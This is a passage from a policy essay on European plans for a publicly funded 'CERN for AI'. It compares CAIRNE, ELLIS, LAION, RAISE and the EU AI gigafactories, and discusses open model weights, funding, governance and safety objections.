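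CLAIRE had the order of events backwards. The public Human Genome Project started in 1990 and Celera in 1998, so the public scientists had an eight-year head start, whereas a European AI laboratory would start well after the companies. The comparison still supports the claim that a public competitor can stop a basic resource from becoming one firm's property, even when the firm works faster. It also supports broad access, because the public project put its sequences online within about a day, free to use. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to release a model's weights, the trained parameters, which anyone could download and run. CLAIRE asked only that state-of-the-art research and technology be "available broadly and publicly", which is much vaguer.

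The human genome also needs sequencing only once, apart from corrections, and the result stays useful for decades, whereas leading AI models stay competitive for only months. BLOOM came out in mid-2022 and, according to Koth, matched GPT-3 on standard benchmarks. But GPT-3 was already two years old, and ChatGPT followed within months. A public laboratory would have to keep training new models for as long as it wanted to offer a real alternative. CERN is a better precedent for that than the genome project, because its treaty secures funding for decades.

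AI models are also easier to misuse than a reference genome. A capable model can help anyone who runs it write malicious software, while a reference genome is of little use to a criminal. Free access would therefore not be as easy a decision for an AI laboratory as it was for the genome scientists.

### Four kinds of openness

A publicly funded laboratory could let its researchers publish their findings, share its data and computers, belong to the public, or release its models' weights. It could do any of these without the others. Governments could own a laboratory outright and still offer its best model only through a website, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

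ELLIS is committed to publishing its research. Under its 2018 letter, joint research involving both industry and public money is "openly publishable", and a country that wants to host a site must subscribe to "open basic research benefitting the public good". "Publishable" means that a company cannot forbid a paper, but researchers need not release everything behind it. ELLIS also allows exceptions for part-time fellows working on projects with their home institution, provided both sides clearly define the fields of work. A start-up founded by ELLIS researchers could also turn a published method into a closed product.

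CLAIRE has promised more on data and computing. In the 2018 vision, Hoos and colleagues wanted the hub to keep datasets "open for researchers across Europe", which would not make them open to the public. The moonshot's data collections would include sensitive data, so even researchers would presumably need permission to use some of them.

CLAIRE is also much firmer than ELLIS about public ownership. In October 2023 Hoos and Irgens wrote that a CERN for AI should be "publicly funded and responsible to the public", with benefits for industry and society at large. In the June statement, however, "publicly owned and operated" describes the infrastructure. The statement leaves open who would own a model that a company and visiting researchers had trained there, and what would happen if a company later turned the work into a product. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) addresses a related problem,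 recommending safeguards to keep publicly funded assets serving the public after an acquisition or restructuring.

Neither network commits in its main proposals to releasing or withholding model weights. This is true of the ELLIS letter, CLAIRE's 2018 vision, its June 2023 statement and the moonshot, and also of the later Science Business article in which Hoos and Irgens list what they want to copy from CERN. CLAIRE's phrase "available broadly and publicly" could describe a free download or a cheap public chatbot. The moonshot also promises to bring critical technology under "European democratic control", which is difficult to combine with open weights because European voters have no control over a copy on a computer outside Europe.

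The nearest thing to a position on openness is LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, sent on 28 April 2023 to about nine members who were negotiating the AI Act. The letter asked for exemptions, where appropriate, for open-source models, and counted the release of data, code and pre-trained models as open source. ELLIS supported it as an organisation, and Hoos and Irgens signed as individuals. CLAIRE is not among the supporting organisations. The letter defended other people's freedom to release models, but did not commit ELLIS, Hoos or Irgens to releasing models from their own future laboratory.

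### LAION's petition

LAION had made its own proposal a month earlier. Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research*, called for an international facility on CERN's scale, with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art processors and oversight by elected institutions. The facility would make models like GPT-4 open source and let researchers see the training data, so they could work out what a model had learned. Smaller companies could adapt the models while keeping control of the weights and their own data. The petition gathered 3,627 signatures, according to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023).

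LAION did not coordinate any of this with CLAIRE. A member told Rüland that the field should concentrate exclusively on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, and that CLAIRE had not fully embraced them. CLAIRE could not focus exclusively on these models because its principle was to cover "all of AI". LAION also took a clear position on openness, which CLAIRE had left vague. Of the three groups' proposals for a facility, only LAION's clearly includes open models.

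The petition qualified its call for openness. The facility would contain safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those for dangerous pathogens, where experts would handle high-risk work. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted the results of safety research to be public, but they did not explain who would decide that a model was too dangerous to release, or whether anyone could make that decision.

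### European open models in 2026

ELLIS began to shift its research towards language and foundation models after ChatGPT, according to Rüland. This was a smaller step for ELLIS than it would have been for CLAIRE, since ELLIS had focused on machine learning from the start. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen is now a partner in OpenEuroLLM, a project to build language models for all the EU's official languages and some others. The project's other partners include universities, supercomputing centres in Barcelona and Jülich, and companies such as Aleph Alpha.

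The OpenEuroLLM partners promise in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* to be "truly open", with public data, documentation, training code and evaluation methods. They have already put much of their code online. Their promise goes well beyond open weights. A researcher interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* described weights without data or training code as merely "open distribution", because users still cannot see how the model was built. One ELLIS institute has therefore agreed, for this project only, to much more openness than the network's founding letter requires.

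Releasing a model openly does not guarantee that anyone will use it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes weights alone as "inert", since most people lack the computers and engineers to run a large model. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* says that people are not using Europe's publicly funded models, and blames bureaucracy, legal caution over copyright and a lack of skill at turning research into products. If this is right, making models "available broadly", in CLAIRE's words, would require a public service with staff and an operating budget, whether or not the laboratory released the weights.

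Europe has a significant private developer of open-weight models, the French company Mistral. But the Center for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* places Mistral behind the frontier and describes Chinese models as the dominant open-weight models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months.

Free models of that quality weaken the case for spending €100 billion. A European hospital can download one, run it on its own computers and keep it even if the developer later stops offering it. *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own*, from Helmholtz, Germany's largest research organisation, accepts that using American and Chinese models is legitimate, but points out that developers decide with each release whether to publish the weights. Europe could therefore lose access to the next generation.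 *Europe and Open Source AI* adds that access alone does not give Europeans the knowledge to steer or replace a model. Both are good reasons to keep people in Europe who can train large models, but they do not show that Europe has to match the leaders every year.

### Safety objections

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, correct faults and cut off a user. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this for the copies, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Lawrence Lessig, the founder of Creative Commons and for decades a champion of free software, compared a model with released weights to a free bomb that nobody can necessarily defuse (Transformer, *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*). *Beyond the Binary* criticises treating openness as a goal in itself and proposes tiers of release instead of a choice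 between open and closed.

Schölkopf and LAION argued in 2023 that openness makes AI safer because outside researchers can audit an open model and find its weaknesses sooner. Jitsev also hoped that open research would produce a model for checking other models. This is a good argument for letting many qualified people inspect a model, but that does not require giving the weights to everyone, and it offers no remedy for a weakness found after release. LAION partly accepts this, since it asks in its letter for the highest-risk systems to be tested in a closed environment with strong security. CLAIRE and ELLIS have not addressed in their own proposals how a model could be recalled after release. The Center for Future Generations does have a rule for its CERN for AI, which would be open where that is responsible and secure where it has to be, but someone would still have to decide which models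 belong in each category.

Some people who work on AI safety oppose the laboratory regardless of how it handles model weights. They think a European project to catch up would probably stay two or three generations behind and would not change what the leading companies do. They see the main safety problem as a lack of enforcement and political will, and would prefer an international treaty with red lines and inspectors, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for Future Generations, however, considers reliable AI an unsolved scientific problem, and does not trust regulation or foreign companies to solve it. It therefore makes solving this problem the core mission of its proposed laboratory.

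A laboratory that is behind could still do useful safety research, because many methods for inspecting models work on older ones, but it would have little influence over a company that ignored its findings. The objection is stronger against the moonshot than against the think tank's design, because CLAIRE and euRobotics made competitive European systems the goal and described AI as "a race that we cannot afford to lose". A laboratory with that goal would be under pressure to release its models quickly, and the proposal has no procedure for holding one back.

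## 2024–2026: the EU adopts the phrase and CAIRNE rejects the result

On 18 July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would "pool all of our resources, similar to the approach taken with CERN". Her wording did not commit her to a CERN for AI. She cited CERN as an example of pooling resources, and the name of the new body recalls the European Research Council, which awards grants and has no laboratories. The Center for Future Generations nevertheless took the proposal as an endorsement of a CERN for AI in *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*.

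At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took credit for having "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", as Hoos and Irgens recount. But Slusallek had called for one in 2017, and the Commission's own scientific advisers had proposed a "CERN for AI in Science" in March 2024, according to CEPS. The Commission then described two new programmes as "akin to a CERN for AI": the AI gigafactories, which provide computing, and its AI-in-science programme, which became RAISE. CLAIRE, which had changed its acronym to CAIRNE after a trademark challenge, rejected both.

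### The AI gigafactories

A gigafactory is a data centre large enough to train the most advanced AI models. Von der Leyen announced the plan in Paris as part of InvestAI, a programme meant to mobilise €200 billion, with €20 billion of it for gigafactories. Interest was strong at first. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations* counts 76 expressions of interest by June 2025, for 60 sites in 16 member states. (EuroHPC is the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers.)

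EuroHPC opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU. LAION's 2023 petition had asked for one public facility of that size. The gigafactories would cost about €30 billion, two thirds of it private money, and companies would lead the consortia that build and run them. The Spanish bid, for example, brings together the national and Catalan governments, a bank, a construction group, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing.

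Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains how the gigafactories are funded. A consortium finances and builds each facility, at a cost of at least €4–5 billion. The EU pays nothing towards construction, but promises to buy computing time once the facility is running, worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Participating countries have to promise at least as much. If the EU promises the maximum and the countries match it exactly, together they will buy time worth about a third of the equipment's cost, and the consortium has to find customers for the remaining capacity.

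Bidders can count large foreign cloud companies, including American ones, as anchor customers, and the EU's sovereignty conditions may not apply to the services those companies run in the gigafactories. Open Future points out that the programme is supposed to reduce these same companies' dominance. The chips will also be American. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get them.

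The EU has committed only €1 billion so far, from the budget that ends in 2027. It plans to spend another €4 billion, but that depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which is still under negotiation. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the dispute over that budget was holding up the gigafactories when the summit took place on 13 November 2026.

The deadline for bids, originally 12 November 2026, has also slipped. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had received no bids and had moved the date to 3 December. The lack of bids does not prove that companies had lost interest, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and they could hardly finish a bid before knowing what their governments would contribute. In November EuroHPC extended the deadline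 for the first of the tender's two lots to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that the extension was meant to let governments get the money through their national budgets. By the end of the month EuroHPC had moved the deadline for the second lot to 30 December.

The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), the facilities should start operating within 18 months of selection, which means the second half of 2028 at best.

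### RAISE

Von der Leyen's research council became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. In 2025 the Commission asked for comments on its plans for AI in science, and CERN, EMBL and two other intergovernmental laboratories replied jointly that June. EMBL's *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025) argues that a European AI Research Council would benefit from the four laboratories' experience with open science and fair access to data, and it names both CAIRNE and ELLIS. CERN and EMBL, the models for the two networks' rival plans, were thus willing to help with the Commission's version, though they had an obvious interest in having a role in it.

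The Commission launched RAISE as a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025, with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, said that it would not create a new physical institute and was about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. Science Business (2025) lists the planned spending:

- €30 million for foundation models in fields such as materials science and climate change
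- €28 million for networks of excellence
- €30 million for a doctoral network
- €32 million for laboratory automation
- €3 million for a secretariat

These add up to €123 million, so the official total presumably leaves something out. Horizon Europe will also put €600 million into the gigafactories. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025) mentions dedicated access for RAISE, so scientists should get computing time in return, but nobody has built the gigafactories yet.

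By the figures in CLAIRE's moonshot proposal, €107 million would run CERN for about four weeks. It is also roughly what the ELLIS letter of 2018 proposed spending on infrastructure for a single laboratory. Part of RAISE closely resembles the networks of excellence that the European Commission funded in 2020. *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, one of the Commission's 2026 calls, requires applicants to form a network of materials science laboratories "operating as a virtual institute across Europe".

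Reactions in Copenhagen were mixed. Kurt Deketelaere, of the League of European Research Universities, called the strategy "quite visionary" but wanted sustained funding. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist and an author of the annual *State of AI* report, said after attending three sessions on RAISE, "I still have no idea what it is in concrete terms". Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure". Others complained that projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning researcher at EMBL, added that Horizon Europe's rules make it hard to change a project's plans as the field develops. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, has said she wants to fix that.

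RAISE was still in its pilot phase in August 2026, when the Commission was recruiting scientists for RAISE's academic advisory board, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). On 15 October the Commission opened the RAISE Hub, which EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes as a website where researchers can find people, data, computing power and expertise. The Hub in CLAIRE's 2018 plan was a building with a computer centre and robotics laboratories.

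The Commission also asked companies and foundations to contribute models, computing, data or money. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists the first contributors, including Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Contributors must show that they support science beyond their direct commercial interests. CERN also joined and announced a partnership with Mistral to build what the Commission calls the largest foundation model in physics.

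### The case for a distributed institute

Russo described the people RAISE is for as a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome. They work with their own instruments, samples and archives, and would get little from a laboratory in another country. Jørgensen, though critical of RAISE, pointed out that some fields mainly need better data while others need computing power or trained people. It would be hard to serve all these fields from one central site. This is a better argument for a distributed institute than most of those ELLIS used against the hub. But it applies to scientists who use AI, and RAISE is also supposed to support fundamental research on AI itself, whose researchers could move more easily.

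A distributed institute also needs no treaty, and the Commission doesn't have to choose a site for it, which had been one of the main obstacles to the hub. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* describes a plan to pool and coordinate computing power, data, talent and research funding. Starting with existing laboratories and programmes should have made this quick, but the expected wait for grants undermines that advantage. Governments would probably need at least as long to negotiate and ratify a treaty, however.

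The Commission also has a strategic argument. Russo said that the United States and China were strong in AI but had no dedicated strategy for using it in science. That advantage ended three weeks later, when President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, an American programme for AI in science. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, said that the research programme starting in 2028 should include a "moonshot" on kinds of AI beyond large language models, and that Europe was "not really trying to chase the train now". This approach avoids having a European laboratory that is always a few generations behind. But it is a gamble, because nobody knows whether a different kind of AI will take over or whether Europeans would build it first.

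The Commission has in effect split the functions of CLAIRE's hub, putting the computers in the gigafactories and the collaboration in RAISE. This is not obviously wrong, since researchers can use a large machine remotely. But neither programme gives scientists an organisation with its own long-term budget, in which they could decide together what to build with the computing power.

### CAIRNE's six attributes

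Hoos and Irgens, now chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE's board, replied in early 2026 that the Commission was taking a widely supported concept and "altering its meaning to suit something else". Their article draws on a CAIRNE report of December 2025, according to *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) by CESAER, an association of European universities of science and technology. In their summary of CAIRNE's findings, Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to six features. The table compares RAISE and the gigafactories with each of them.

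| What CERN has, according to CAIRNE | RAISE | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty between governments | No. The Commission set it up as a pilot. | No. The legal basis is an EU regulation from 2026. |
| Independence from industry, single countries and the Commission, with public funding only | No. The Commission runs it, and companies contribute resources. | No. Industry leads the consortia and private investors provide most of the money. |
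| A governing body with one scientific and one political delegate per country | No. The Commission has been recruiting an academic advisory board. | No. Consortia run the facilities, and governments take part mainly as customers. |
| Substantial, stable, long-term funding | No. The pilot has €107 million, and expansion depends on the next EU budget. | Partly. The sums are large, but the EU has committed only €1 billion. |
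| Talent, money and equipment in one place | No. It links existing laboratories. | Partly. Each has a huge number of chips, but there would be up to seven and they are not research centres. |
| Scientists from all member states who visit and then go home | Partly. It pays for networks and doctoral training, but has no common site to visit. | No. Users across the participating countries can buy or receive computing time. |

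Hoos and Irgens are right that the EU has not created a CERN for AI. But the poor scores are not surprising, since CAIRNE drew up the criteria after the Commission had announced both programmes. The Commission could not have met the first two criteria by itself, because only governments can found an organisation independent of it.

The criteria also don't show which of CERN's features matter most. Hoos and Irgens look at one successful organisation and assume that its main characteristics explain its success. EMBL, by comparison, has a similar legal basis and funding but no single centre, which suggests that the treaty may matter more than having everyone in one place. Chatham House, a British think tank, also stresses the treaty, arguing that CERN's legal status and direct contributions from governments protect it from political pressure. The gigafactories support this point, since they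 are waiting for both national budgets and the next EU budget.

ELLIS's founders wanted an intergovernmental organisation too. CAIRNE is now asking for a treaty, which ELLIS included in its first letter and CLAIRE's vision document left open.

### How CAIRNE's request has changed

In 2018 CLAIRE's founders said their project would be more distributed than CERN and would work much more closely with industry, which was supposed to provide some of the money. Hoos and Irgens now list physical concentration among the reasons for CERN's success, and want only public funding, to protect decisions from private interests. They have kept the idea of visiting scientists who later return home.

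Hoos and Irgens also no longer propose that the Commission found the laboratory. They want "a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries" to create it. CLAIRE considered a small group of committed nations in its 2018 memo, but rejected the idea on the grounds that Europe needed everyone's talent. A coalition would be easier to assemble than all 27 member states, and could include countries outside the EU such as Britain and Switzerland. But Hoos and Irgens do not name a site, a budget or a country willing to start. In December 2026, European countries agreed on a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, but chose a public-private venture, which would fail CAIRNE's second criterion.

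The computing needs of large models probably explain part of the change, and the Commission's use of the phrase may explain the rest. The founders had described a distributed "CERN for AI" with close ties to industry. RAISE and the gigafactories together fit that description fairly well, except that they lack the hub and have a much smaller research budget. CAIRNE therefore needed a stricter definition if it wanted to deny that the Commission had delivered a "CERN for AI".

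### Other plans for a European centre

The Center for Future Generations wants to create its CERN for AI under EU law instead of through a new treaty, at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. Its 2024 plan has a single site for researchers and one to five separate computing sites, with governments and businesses sharing the benefits. Like CAIRNE, the think tank would admit like-minded countries from outside the EU. *Building CERN for AI*, its later blueprint, borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency, whose programme managers have unusual freedom to start and stop projects.

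The think tank also wants to change RAISE rather than replace it. *The RAISE trilemma* warns that the programme could become "everything and nothing at once" and proposes an independent institution with a central hub for foundational research and a distributed network around it, which is very close to what CLAIRE proposed in 2018. Working through EU law would let the institution build on RAISE and use the EU budget, but would also expose it to the budget disputes that have delayed the gigafactories. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 European scientists and business leaders, has a section on "flagship institutions" and warns that anything missing from the 2028–2034 budget will not exist before 2035. CAIRNE's coalition could avoid that deadline by funding the laboratory directly, if its members could raise the money nationally.

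Prominent scientists have also called for a European research centre on AI, in a manifesto they presented at the University of Bologna. The physicists Pierluigi Contucci and Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate, had invited them. Tremolada's *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?* describes the proposed centre as compact, public and independent, with shared computing and equal attention to theory and applications. The centre would work with companies under transparent rules. The signatories include Yann LeCun, whom Tremolada calls Meta's chief scientist. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, so the manifesto probably dates from before then.

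Bernhard Schölkopf, one of ELLIS's founders, also signed, which suggests that the old division among researchers may be weakening. But Tremolada lists him under the Max Planck Institute, and his signature did not commit ELLIS. The Bologna centre is quite different from CLAIRE's hub. It would be small and would try to attract research teams of its own, which Hoos had warned against in 2018.
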